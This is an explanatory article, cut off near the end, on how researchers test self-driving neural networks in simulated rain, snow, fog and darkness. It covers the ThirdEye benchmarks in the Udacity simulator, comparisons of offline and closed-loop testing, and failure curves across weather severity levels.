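# Testing self-driving networks in simulated weather they were not trained on: extreme and moderate conditions

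## What is being tested when a driving network meets unfamiliar weather?

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands for a self-driving car. To test its safety in unfamiliar weather, researchers train it on a sunny virtual road, then darken the sky or add rain, snow or fog, and count how often the car leaves the road. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) assembled two sets of these tests in a driving simulator from the online-education company Udacity. One set combines harsh weather with poor light, and the other keeps the sunny light and adds a single kind of weather at varying strength. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) later drew on the same collection.

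### Lane keeping by imitation

The network's only task in these tests is to keep the car on the road, which it learns by imitating a human driver. A camera records the view while a person drives, and training adjusts the network until its steering resembles the person's on the same images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) traces this approach through ALVINN, a small network from 1989, and DAVE, a radio-controlled car that learned to cross a junk-filled alley but crashed about every 20 metres.

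*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, the network in the Udacity tests, which the team built at the chipmaker NVIDIA as a road-going successor to DAVE. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while the team recorded the driver's steering from the car's internal data link. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. The network has five convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and three further layers that turn those features into one steering value. Training reduced the mean squared difference between that value and the desired steering command. The network learned to detect the outline of the road from the steering signal alone, without labels for lane markings or road edges.

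In its simplest form, such a network takes an image and outputs a steering angle. Stocco and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image of 140 by 320 pixels and outputs a number between −25 (full left) and +25 (full right) degrees. That range is specific to the simulator. NVIDIA's original network instead output the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r, which does not depend on a particular car's geometry and passes smoothly through zero on a straight road.

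Recordings of good driving are not enough to train on, because a good driver rarely strays to the edge of the lane and so rarely shows how to return. Bojarski and colleagues warned that without such examples the car would slowly drift off the road. They added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each paired with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The finished system steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

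DAVE-2 is an end-to-end system, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands. Other self-driving systems divide the work among modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Grewal and colleagues note that the two designs coexist, but they left modular systems for future work. The failure rates from the Udacity tests are therefore weak evidence about how a modular car with several kinds of sensor would perform.

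### Unfamiliar means unlike the training data

The conditions a network was trained in are its nominal conditions, which in the Udacity tests means sunny daytime driving. Anything unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Both terms are relative to a network's training set, so no weather is OOD in itself. Bojarski and colleagues collected their data in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night. Snow was therefore nominal for their DAVE-2, but it is OOD for the DAVE-2 in the simulator, which was trained only on sunny driving. Stocco and colleagues say that they could have chosen snow as the nominal condition. If a network that was never trained on snow crashes in simulated snow, that is not evidence that this type of network cannot learn to drive in it.

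A network of this kind cannot reject an image. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the warning program SelfOracle, describes a network trained only on highways that is given an image of a narrow city street. The network still outputs a steering angle, with no indication that the angle is a guess.

### An odd image, a wrong angle and a car off the road

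An unusual image, a wrong steering angle and a failure of the car are different events, and one does not necessarily cause the next.

Whether an image is unusual depends on the input alone, so an unusual image does not always mean that the car will fail. The SelfOracle paper illustrates this with four laps of one track: sun, light rain, sun again, and heavy rain at night. In light rain the images were measurably less familiar and the car stopped following the centre of the road, but it stayed on the road. In heavy rain at night it drove off. A car can also fail in ordinary weather. For *ThirdEye*, Stocco and colleagues ran mutants, driving networks that had been made faulty on purpose during training, in ordinary sunshine, and one of them missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road.

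A wrong steering angle is hard to define. A network that reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 has made a mistake, but a bend has no single correct steering angle. The angle depends on speed, among other things. In an example from the SelfOracle paper, a network might steer at some angle at 60 miles per hour and at half that angle at 30. Stocco and colleagues also point out that even when the best angle is known, it is difficult to decide beforehand how large a deviation should count as an error.

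They therefore say that a network misbehaves when its outputs cause the whole car to break its requirements. Jerky steering could count, but they study only collisions and cases where the car leaves the road. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical testing, uses similar criteria, counting driving off-road or harming people, other vehicles or the surroundings. An inaccurate steering angle alone is not a failure by these criteria. The Udacity simulator automatically flags each frame as on or off the track.

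### How small errors add up

A driving network's mistakes change the images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far left, the camera takes its next picture from farther left. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) calculate that at 30 kilometres per hour, an error of about 2.5 degrees puts the car one metre off the lane centre after 2.7 seconds. Simple geometry gives about the same result. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, so a path 2.5 degrees off course ends 22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 metres to the side. This assumes that the car's heading is off by a constant 2.5 degrees. If the wheels were held 2.5 degrees off instead, the car would keep turning and reach one metre off centre sooner.

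The order of the steering errors matters as much as their size. Suppose one network alternates between erring one degree to the left and one degree to the right, while another always errs one degree to the left. Both have the same average absolute error, but the first car wobbles around its lane while the second leaves it. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between unrelated errors, which may cause only slight oscillation, and a steady bias to one side, which eventually ends in a crash.

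Drift also takes the camera to places the human driver seldom went. Rain may cause a car to drift towards the verge, where the network has to handle both the rain and an unfamiliar viewpoint. Because drift can also happen in sunshine, NVIDIA's recovery images matter there too.

Testing on recorded images leaves all of this out. Engineers feed the network a fixed sequence of pictures and compare each predicted angle with the recorded one, usually through the mean absolute error:

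MAE = (1/n) × Σ |recorded angle − predicted angle|

Here n is the number of images. The predictions steer nothing, and the next picture always comes from where the original driver went.

Codevilla and colleagues measured how well a network's error on recorded driving predicts its success when it drives. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, and evaluated them repeatedly during training, on recordings and in simulated driving. In a town and a weather setting absent from training, the squared steering error on ordinary forward-facing recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 in absolute value with the share of trips completed. They computed that figure on the better half of the networks, which excludes the easy cases where a network predicts very badly and also drives very badly. Two of their networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066,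 but one completed 4 percent of its trips and the other 56 percent. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from two side cameras, which fits the idea that a network's success depends heavily on how it behaves away from the ideal path.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared recorded-image and closed-loop results scenario by scenario. They tested three steering networks from a public Udacity competition, each in 90 scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan, with settings that included rain, snow and fog. A network passed the recorded-image test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop test if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane centre, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay on the road.

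| Network | Both tests agree | Passed on recordings, failed in the loop | Failed on recordings, passed in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 49 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 33 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 36 | 53 | 1 |

In total, the recorded-image test missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures and flagged only 2 of the 46 successful drives. In one missed failure, the error on every image was below one degree, but the car still ended more than 1.5 metres off centre. The two successful drives it flagged were near the thresholds, on roads too short for the drift to develop.

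These proportions may not hold for other networks, because the three tested here had learned from real video and drove badly in PreScan from the start, failing in 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios. The more informative result is that a large error on recordings reliably indicates that a network will drive badly, but a small error does little to show that it will drive well.

The same researchers then looked for conditions under which the less demanding test would be enough, but found no rule that predicted when the two tests would agree with more than 71 percent accuracy. The type of weather appeared in the final rules for only one network, Komanda, which uses the full camera image. The other two crop it, and Autumn keeps only the bottom half. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 also received a strip from below the horizon. When a network's input excludes the sky, a darker sky affects that input only by changing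 the light on the road, so an image that looks drastically different to a person may differ much less in the part the network receives.

### Two causes of failure

Stocco and colleagues sort failures by two root causes taken from the 2019 version of SOTIF, a safety standard whose name is short for "safety of the intended functionality". External unknown conditions are rare or unexpected surroundings that the network was not trained to handle, such as a new type of road or weather. Internal uncertain conditions are faults inside the network, such as poor training data, an unsuitable architecture or badly chosen training settings. Grewal and colleagues repeat this division in 2024.

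*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current edition of the standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of the electronics. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific circumstance of a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction, and a functional insufficiency as a gap in the system's specification or performance. In this model, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency, so both contribute to the same failure, whereas the researchers' two causes read more like alternatives.

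The difference affects how one interprets a crash in the snow. Snow is the trigger, and the insufficiency is that the network learned only from sunny images. One could classify the crash under unknown outside conditions or, equally well, under poor training data, which Stocco and colleagues list among the internal faults. Their experiments separate the categories by procedure: the weather tests change the surroundings and keep the network fixed, while the mutant tests change the network and keep the weather sunny. The labels therefore show what the experimenters changed but do not explain what went wrong inside the network.

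### Why researchers provoke failures in a simulator

The first reason to use simulation is safety, because it is too dangerous to test whether a real car will leave the road in a night-time snowstorm. Recordings of real driving can't replace simulation because they lack the feedback loop and often the weather too. For example, the Udacity test recordings that Ul Haq and colleagues used contain only sunny scenes.

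A simulator also gives the experimenter control. The same network can drive the same lap twice with only the rain changed, which is impossible on a public road, and the program tracks the car's exact position relative to the road. However, simulation can take a long time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours of it for a little over 700 scenarios. The rendered weather, though controlled, also may not match real weather.

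Experimenters can use that control in different ways. In the four laps of the SelfOracle paper, the car stayed on the road in light rain but left it in heavy rain at night. Both the rain and the light had changed, so the cause could have been either one or the two together. An experimenter who strengthens only the rain and keeps the scene in daylight can look for the point at which the car fails, but learns nothing about how it drives in the dark. ISO's definition of triggering covers both designs, since it allows for several conditions and for conditions that develop gradually. It is still unclear whether experimenters learn the same thing about a driving network from a very harsh test as from a graded one, or whether a network can look equally unsafe in both for different reasons.

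## How does a simulator produce night, rain, snow and fog?

The weather in the Udacity tests comes from an extension that Stocco and colleagues wrote for SelfOracle. Udacity built the simulator to teach students how a network can copy human driving, and released the source code in February 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017). The simulator runs on Unity, a general-purpose game engine. It has a training mode, in which a person drives while the program records images and steering, and an autonomous mode, in which a network drives. The extension adds a third track, a component that changes the light and weather while the network drives, and another that records failures.

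### A day that lasts a minute

The extension produces night by rotating a sun and a moon around the centre of the scene at each update, so the shadows of all objects turn and lengthen. The strength of the light changes linearly between a set minimum and maximum. The extension switches the sun off at sunset, because a sun below the ground would light the scene from underneath, and switches it on again at sunrise.

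Stocco and colleagues set the length of a full day to 60 seconds. The sun turns 6 degrees a second, so a shadow across a bend can shift noticeably while the car drives through it. The researchers describe a moon but no headlights, so the network may have had less light to steer by than a real car has at night.

### Rain, snow and fog as particles

The extension produces weather with Unity's particle system, the engine component that draws large numbers of small moving objects. The system creates particles continuously and moves them by fixed rules. A script keeps the particles around the car as it drives, so the engine does not have to fill the whole landscape with rain. The emission rate, which is the number of new particles per second, sets the strength of an effect.

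| Effect | Lightest (particles per second) | Heaviest (particles per second) | New particles between two images, lightest to heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 | 10,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Fog | 100 | 2,000 | 10 to 200 |
| Snow | 100 | 800 | 10 to 80 |

The last column assumes 10 images a second, the low end of the 10 to 13 at which Stocco and colleagues recorded their training data.

We cannot tell from these rates whether heavy snow is milder than heavy rain. The number of particles in the scene at any moment is the emission rate multiplied by how long each particle lasts. If raindrops last half a second, for example, a rate of 10,000 a second puts 5,000 of them in the scene. Size and transparency also matter, since one fog particle can be a large, soft patch. Stocco and colleagues do not report sizes or lifetimes, so readers cannot convert the rates into millimetres of rain an hour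 or metres of visibility.

Other tools use physical units. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) covers a test framework for the robot simulator Webots. The user sets fog by visibility range, which is 700 metres in the tutorial's example. ASAM's *Class Weather*, a page of an industry standard for describing driving tests, also defines fog by visual range, and defines precipitation by type and intensity.

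During a Udacity run, the emission rate rises and falls linearly in a 60-second loop. If the rise and the fall take 30 seconds each, the rain rate changes by 330 particles per second every second. It is below 1,000 particles per second for about 9 percent of the time, or five and a half seconds in each minute, and the run is never completely dry.

The program also changes the sun's intensity and colour, and the skybox (the image surrounding the scene), to suit the chosen effect. A run labelled only "rain" therefore has different light as well as falling drops.

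### What each effect does to the image

Suppose the road has a brightness of 90 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the grass beside it has a brightness of 150. The difference of 60 marks the road's edge.

Darkness scales down the brightness of the whole image. With a fifth of the light, the road drops to 18 and the grass to 30, a difference of 12. The edge between them is still there, but it is fainter at every distance.

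Fog depends on distance. A standard approximation mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

new brightness = t × old brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness

Here t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. If t halves every 20 metres, the difference between road and grass is 30 at 20 metres but only about 2 at 100 metres, so the road just ahead stays visible while the next bend disappears. The Udacity fog only approximates this pattern, because it consists of separate particles near the car.

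Rain and snow cover scattered pixels and leave the neighbouring ones almost unchanged, although very dense precipitation also veils the image. The covered pixels differ from one image to the next. At 30 mph and ten images a second, the car moves 1.3 metres between images, and many of the drops in view are new each time.

This difference in timing could affect how the car fails. Drops that change from image to image may push the steering alternately left and right, whereas darkness and fog persist over many images and can more easily produce a steady error to one side, which is more dangerous. The networks also differ in how they handle timing. Chauffeur, one of the three that Stocco and colleagues tested, combines features from the 100 previous images, which cover about 8 to 10 seconds of driving. That might average out individual drops, but it would not remove darkness that lasts as long.

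A new skybox changes the colour and strength of the light without covering any part of the road. Training may have prepared the networks best for this change. Stocco and colleagues altered 60 percent of their training data by flipping and shifting images, adding shadows and changing the brightness. The training images therefore included some unusually dim or bright roads, even though all the recorded driving was sunny. None of the alterations they list adds raindrops, snowflakes or mist.

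### Recording failures and restarting the car

Stocco and colleagues detected failures using colliders, invisible shapes that a game engine uses to register contact between objects. They fitted one around the car's body. As long as it touches only the road, the car is on the track. When it touches anything else, the program records either a crash into an object or an "out-of-bound episode", meaning that the car has left the road.

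The program then restarts the car. Invisible waypoints divide each track into sectors. If the car fails between two waypoints, the program marks that sector as incomplete and places the car at the second waypoint, facing along the road. The researchers could therefore record many failures in one simulation. Their data contain 765 labelled failures, more than ten per simulation on average.

The restart after a failure removes any drift that the car had built up and skips the rest of the sector, so a network that fails often drives less of the track. The image counts are consistent with this. Runs in nominal conditions produced about 13,600 images each and runs in unfamiliar conditions about 10,400, though differences in speed could have contributed. Counting failures per lap would slightly understate how badly the worst networks drive, because they skip the most road.

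### Weather and place change together

The car's top speed was 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), so it could cover up to about 800 metres in one 60-second cycle. During a cycle, the rain went from light to heavy and back while the car passed bends, slopes and bridges. If the car left the road when the rain was heaviest, the cause could have been the rain or the bend it was on.

Repeating laps helps only if the car reaches the same place at a different point in the weather cycle. On an imaginary 1,200-metre track, a lap at top speed takes about 90 seconds, and the rain is heaviest 30 seconds into each 60-second cycle. The car reaches a bend 400 metres from the start after 30 seconds, in the heaviest rain, and returns to it after 120 seconds, when the rain is lightest. If it fails there on the first lap but stays on the road on the second, the rain probably mattered. On an 800-metre track, each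 lap would take one full cycle, so the car would meet the bend in the same rain every time.

Stocco and colleagues chose the 60-second cycle by trial, so that the networks would drive every stretch of these short tracks in all conditions. For example, they say the networks crossed a bridge on the Lake track at dawn, by day, at sunset and at night, and in the lightest and heaviest weather. But each run had only two laps, so a car passed any one point at most twice, and it would take several runs to cover all the conditions they describe.

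### Seventy-two simulations

Stocco and colleagues tested three networks: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, a simple network with three convolutional layers. They trained them on 124,638 images from ten laps of each track, driven in both directions, aiming for each network to complete several sunny laps without failing. Testing a network in rain reveals little about the effect of rain if the network already fails in the sun.

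They then ran every network on all three tracks, called Lake, Jungle and Mountain, in eight conditions:

- nominal conditions, as in training
- one change at a time: the day/night cycle, rain, snow or fog
- the day/night cycle together with rain, with snow or with fog

That makes 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 simulations of two laps each. Of these, 9 were nominal, 36 had a single condition and 27 had combined conditions. Rain and fog never occurred together.

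Each combination of network, track and condition had one simulation run. Particles and small timing differences can change what happens from run to run, and a single run can't show how much. If a network fails once or twice more in one condition than in another on the same track, that is therefore weak evidence that the condition is harder.

In the combined runs, the day/night cycle and the weather loop both last 60 seconds, so the heaviest rain falls at the same time of day in every cycle. If that time is noon, the run contains no heavy rain at midnight. Loops of different lengths, such as 60 and 70 seconds, would have produced many more combinations of weather and time of day.

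### Separate settings in CARLA

In the urban driving simulator CARLA, the experimenter controls the weather through fourteen numerical settings, defined in the source file *WeatherParameters.h*. Cloudiness, precipitation, puddles, wetness, fog density and dust each run from 0 to 100. The sun's height runs from −90 to 90 degrees, with 0 at the horizon. Other settings control the wind, the distance at which fog begins and how the air scatters light. By default, the sun is at 75 degrees and there is no cloud, rain or fog. CARLA has no setting for snow, so these controls alone cannot reproduce the Udacity snow tests. The settings and their defaults stayed the same when CARLA moved from Unreal Engine 4 to Unreal Engine 5. Its current documentation describes release 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8.

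Numeric settings make it easy to change one weather condition while holding another constant. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes such a test of Openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The researchers combined CARLA's heaviest rain with fog at 15 percent of its maximum, in mid-afternoon light. They then kept the rain the same and varied the fog from 5 to 100 percent. They ran the night test in clear weather with the headlights on.

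Weather settings can overlap in their effects on the image. In CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, the code that turns the settings into light, cloudiness also dims the sun, from an intensity of about 100,000 under a clear sky to 1,200 under full cloud. An experimenter who raises only the cloudiness therefore also changes the light on the road, much as a new skybox does in the Udacity simulator.

The same setting can also produce different images in different releases. Comments in that code describe an older light curve on which the sun fell from 100,000 lux at 1 degree above the horizon to 5 lux at half a degree below it, so day changed almost directly to night. The newer code fades the sunlight gradually until the sun is 10 degrees below the horizon, when one ten-thousandth of the light remains. When the sun is 3 degrees below the horizon, the older curve gives night and the newer one dusk. Anyone comparing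 two studies of night driving in CARLA needs to know which release each used, as well as the settings.

CARLA's weather changes only what the car's sensors record. *1st. World and client*, a page of CARLA's user guide, notes that weather does not affect the physics, so a wet road gives as much grip as a dry one. The documentation of Scenic, a language for writing test scenarios, adds that the wind slants the rain but does not push the car, and that puddles affect only the colour camera. Puddles can still matter to a network that relies on that camera, because *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that their reflections can confuse image recognition. Stocco and colleagues also describe only visual changes in the Udacity simulator. This makes failures easier to interpret, since a car that leaves a snowy road there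 has not skidded. But neither simulator, used this way, tests loss of grip, one of the main dangers of driving in rain and snow.

### Weather painted onto finished images

Researchers can also edit the finished image instead of changing the scene. The benchmark *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) does this with images from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real roads. It uses the image-editing library imgaug to add each effect at three strengths. Rain is set to densities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20. Snow is set to levels 1, 3 and 5, and fog uses the same levels with a grey mask of 10, 30 or 50 percent.

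imgaug paints fog and cloud as a semi-transparent layer whose density the user can adjust. The mixing works as in the fog formula above, except that an ordinary photograph contains no distances, so the layer cannot thicken with depth. With a uniform grey mask of 30 percent, the difference between road and grass shrinks from 60 to 42 both at 20 metres and at 100. The fog in the earlier example reduced it to 30 and 2. A network could cope with the painted version and still fail in fog that hides the next bend.

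Painting rain onto an image cannot easily change the light in the scene either. The shadows of a sunny day remain, and the road does not become shiny. Generative models, which can redraw a whole image from a text prompt, are a newer option. CARLA has included one since 2025 (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025).

Unlike a particle system, painting works on real photographs, and every altered image has an original that is identical apart from the effect. An experimenter can run the network on both and attribute any change in steering to the effect. Tests on recorded images still lack feedback, with the weaknesses that Codevilla and colleagues and Ul Haq and colleagues measured. Researchers can add feedback by painting each frame of a running simulation before the network receives it, but they then have to decide how the effect moves. If the software scatters new drops at random in every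 frame, the rain flickers, whereas a drop in a particle system follows a path through the scene and can appear in several images in a row.

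## What separates the extreme benchmark from the moderate one?

The main difference between the two weather sets in *ThirdEye* is the light. For the extreme benchmark, Stocco and colleagues took 21 runs from SelfOracle's published materials. In these runs the sky darkens or the sun sets, usually with rain, snow or fog. For the moderate benchmark they made 30 new runs, each with one kind of weather under ordinary sunshine. They used the same DAVE-2 network for both sets.

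| | Extreme benchmark | Moderate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 21 | 30 |
| Conditions | Day/night cycle; rain; snow; fog; day/night with rain, with snow and with fog | Rain, snow or fog, one at a time |
| Light | Altered skybox or day/night cycle | Sunny, as in training |
| Strength of the weather | Rises and falls in a 60-second loop | Ten levels, from 10% to 100% |
| Origin | Recorded for SelfOracle | Recorded for ThirdEye |

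The moderate benchmark has no night runs. Stocco and colleagues left out the day/night cycle because it had no strength they could raise in steps the way they did with rain.

### "Moderate" refers to the light

Stocco and colleagues call one benchmark extreme because of its "severe illumination conditions", so even a drizzle counts as extreme if the sky is dark. The moderate benchmark goes up to 100 percent rain, snow and fog, and would include a downpour in bright sunshine.

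Some moderate runs may contain more precipitation than the extreme ones. The rain in an extreme run averages 5,050 particles per second, halfway between its lightest and heaviest rates. If 100 percent in the moderate set means a steady 10,000, a run at that level has about twice as much rain on average, and all five levels from 60 percent upwards exceed the extreme average. The 10 percent runs, however, are close to dry. An average over the whole moderate set therefore mixes very light rain with very heavy rain, all in good light.

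This comparison depends on what the percentages mean, which Stocco and colleagues do not specify. Ten percent rain could be a tenth of the maximum (1,000 particles per second), a tenth of the way from the minimum to the maximum (1,090), or the lowest of ten equally spaced levels (100). For snow, a tenth of the maximum would be 80 particles per second, less than the lightest snow in the SelfOracle runs. All three readings give the same heaviest rain, but the lightest rain could differ tenfold.

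*ASE 2022*, a public copy of the guide to ThirdEye's code, does not give the conversion either. According to the guide, the team shares the simulator and driving data on request because the files are several gigabytes. *ADS Testing with Attention* (Prazeres, 2023), a master's dissertation by one of ThirdEye's authors, describes the two sets in the same terms as the original paper.

### Other differences between the sets

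The extreme benchmark includes combined conditions, and the moderate one does not. Three of the seven extreme conditions pair the day/night cycle with a kind of weather, and a fourth is the cycle alone. If each condition has three runs, the sun sets in 12 of the 21 runs, while rain, snow and fog each appear in only six. A network that drives badly in the dark would therefore do badly on more than half of the extreme benchmark, even if it drove well in rain.

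The closest match between the two sets is an extreme run labelled "rain" and a moderate run with heavy rain. Even these differ in the colour and brightness of the whole scene because of the altered skybox.

Even the published pictures are hard to compare. *ThirdEye* illustrates the difference between the extreme and moderate sets with a snowy image from each. Grewal and colleagues show example images they credit to *ThirdEye*, but they label the extreme one "night+snow". If their label is right, the picture of extreme snow also shows the effect of night.

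The two benchmarks may also differ in how the weather changes over time. Stocco and colleagues say they ran the moderate tests at ten intensities, which probably means one constant level per run. In that case, the car takes every bend in the same rain, and the experimenter can compare its driving on one bend across all ten levels, which a single lap in looping weather does not allow.

The 60-second loop may instead have stayed on in the moderate runs, with the percentage setting only its peak. The description in *ThirdEye* does not rule this out. In that case, a run at 50 percent would swing between very light and medium rain. A run at 100 percent would have the same average amount of rain as an extreme run, and the two sets would no longer differ in how the weather changes during a lap.

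The two benchmarks may also use different roads. The extreme set has 21 runs for seven conditions, which fits one run of each condition on each of the simulator's three tracks. Stocco and colleagues also recorded 21 adverse runs with DAVE-2 for SelfOracle. In the moderate set, three kinds of weather at ten levels each account for all 30 runs, leaving none to repeat the tests on other tracks. If the extreme set covers three tracks and the moderate set one, a difficult bend on the Mountain track could cause failures in the extreme runs that could not have occurred in the moderate ones.

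Other details make the three-track reading less certain. The SelfOracle runs lasted two laps, but *ThirdEye* describes all the weather runs as one lap long. Grewal and colleagues trained their own networks for these benchmarks on "more than 32k images" from the SelfOracle data, which contain 32,243 images of the Lake track. This would make sense if the tests took place only on Lake, with three runs of each extreme condition. However, they also say they kept only networks that could complete several laps "in each track". They describe the extreme set as both 7 simulations and 21, so its stated size doesn't settle the question.

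Grewal and colleagues also report that the team recorded the sets on different machines and at different frame rates. The frame rate affects how researchers measure warnings. Earlier work treated 15 images as one second of driving, but at 10 images per second they cover 1.5 seconds, so Grewal and colleagues calculated the actual frame rate of each run.

The frame rate could also affect the driving itself if the network issues one steering command per image. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres between commands at 10 per second and 0.9 metres at 15 per second, so the network would have fewer chances to correct a drift on the slower machine. We don't know whether this changed any result, but it is another reason to compare each set with its own sunny run. Stocco and colleagues recorded three such runs, one for each weather set and one for the set of faulty networks, and used them to decide how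 unusual a reading must be to trigger a warning.

Because the two sets differ in so many ways, a higher failure rate in the extreme set would not show that more severe weather causes more failures. The dim light or the road could be the cause, and the precipitation may have been no heavier than in the moderate set.

### Tests that neither set contains

The table arranges the runs by light and weather to show which comparisons are possible. I assumed that the weather stayed at a constant level throughout each moderate run.

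| Light | No weather | Weather in a 60-second loop | Weather at ten fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Sunny comparison runs | Not tested | Moderate benchmark |
| Altered skybox | Not tested | Extreme: rain, snow, fog | Not tested |
| Day/night cycle | Extreme: day/night | Extreme: day/night with rain, snow or fog | Not tested |

The most useful missing test is the altered skybox without any particles. If the car leaves the road in an extreme run labelled "snow", repeating the run with the same sky and no snow would show whether the gloomy light was enough to cause the failure. The day/night cycle cannot replace this test because it moves the sun and shadows, which changes the light differently from an overcast sky.

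A run with looping snow under the sunny sky would test whether the snow was enough to cause the failure without the gloomy light. The moderate runs are close to this test, but if their snow was constant, they also differ from the extreme runs in how the weather changes over the lap. So even if the car copes with 100 percent snow in the moderate set, the light may not be what caused the failure in the extreme one.

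The sets also lack night runs in which the rain increases in steps. The moderate runs could show how much rain makes a car fail in daylight, but a car that copes with 80 percent rain by day might fail at 30 percent after dark. To test that, an experimenter would need to fix the sun in one position while increasing the rain. The experimenter could also test darkness alone by fixing the sun a little lower in each run. The light limits in the Udacity extension are already adjustable, so adding fixed light levels should not require a new simulator.

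Neither benchmark combines two kinds of precipitation or adds fog to rain. This leaves out some ordinary bad weather, since heavy rain often makes distant objects harder to see as well as covering the view with drops.

### Faulty networks in sunshine

The third set in *ThirdEye* keeps the sunny weather and changes the network. Stocco and colleagues collected 20 one-lap runs by mutants, deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2. The mutants came from DeepCrime, a program that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) developed for mutation testing, in which engineers introduce known faults into a system and check whether their tests expose them. Humbatova and colleagues report that most of DeepCrime's mutants are "killable", meaning a test can distinguish them from the original, but not so broken that distinguishing them is trivial.

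*ASE 2022* lists 18 of these mutants by type of fault:

- Eight use a different activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input.
- Four have a different dropout rate, the share of neurons that training switches off at random to stop the network from memorising its examples.
- Three add a penalty on large connection strengths inside the network.
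- Two learned from data with altered steering labels.
- One uses a different loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

The list has 18 mutants, but there were 20 runs. Two mutants may be missing from the list, or some may have driven more than once.

Only the two mutants with altered labels have faulty training data, and none of the 18 has a gap in its data, such as missing images of sharp bends. DAVE-2 does have such a gap in the weather runs, because its training data included no rain or snow. The mutants therefore represent a different weakness from the one the weather exposes.

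In a weather run, the images become unusual at about the same time as the driving gets worse. A monitor, a program that runs beside the network and warns of a coming failure, could score well just by recognising unusual images, even with no information about the network's state. In a mutant run, the images stay sunny and familiar until the car begins to stray, so a monitor that warns in time must detect something about how the network is processing the images or how the car is moving.

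If researchers tested only in rain and snow, they might think the weather caused failures that would also have happened on a sunny day.

*ThirdEye* never tests a mutant (a faulty network) in bad weather. A network with a mild fault might manage a bend in sunshine, and a well-trained network might manage it in rain, but the faulty network might leave the road in rain. A real car can face both problems at once, so this is another gap in the tests.

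### Counting the failures

Stocco and colleagues count 349 failures across the three sets. The mutants caused 66 percent of them (about 230) and the weather 34 percent (about 119). That is an average of 11.5 failures per mutant run and 2.3 per weather run.

The fivefold difference between these averages may partly reflect how the tests were chosen, so it does not show that faulty training is five times as dangerous as bad weather. Stocco and colleagues selected mutants that sometimes failed but that they had confirmed could drive, and discarded those that failed consistently from the start of the run. They set the weather conditions in advance, however, and included low levels that may have caused the network no trouble. They give a similar explanation, noting that mutation testing introduces faults systematically, while the weather tests increase in severity.

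The total also depends on how researchers count failures. Grewal and colleagues count 265 failures in the same three sets, 84 fewer, possibly because the two teams separated failures differently. If a car leaves the road, restarts and leaves it again two seconds later, one researcher may record two failures where another records one.

Neither team reports how many of the 119 weather failures occurred in the extreme benchmark and how many in the moderate one, although this would be the simplest way to compare the two. If 89 occurred in the extreme set and 30 in the moderate set, the network failed about four times per extreme run and once per moderate run. If the split was 49 and 70, it failed 2.3 times per run in both, and the sunny light made no visible difference to the total. Both splits fit the published figures, so finding out which is closer to the truth would require requesting the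 driving data and counting the failures in each set.

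## What does raising one kind of weather step by step reveal?

A severity sweep can show how much rain makes a car leave the road, which a failure total for a whole benchmark does not. The experimenter raises one condition in steps, keeps the rest of the test the same, and records how often the car fails at each step. If the road, light and speed really stay the same, a clear rise in failures must come from the condition that changed.

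### The failure curve

The share of laps on which the car fails, plotted against the intensity of the weather, forms a failure curve. A common way to describe one is the logistic function:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the intensity and F(x) is the probability that the car fails on a lap. The car fails on half its laps at intensity x*, and β sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two networks both have x* at 55 percent rain. Network A, with a β of 0.1, gets worse gradually, while Network B, with a β of 0.5, gets worse almost at once.

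| Rain intensity (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails on (% of laps) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 38 | 62 | 82 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| B fails on (% of laps) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the ten levels, both networks fail on half their laps, so the average alone would rank them as equals. They are far from equal for an engineer who accepts failure on at most 5 percent of laps. Rearranging the formula gives the intensity at which a network reaches any chosen failure probability F:

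x = x* + ln(F / (1 − F)) / β

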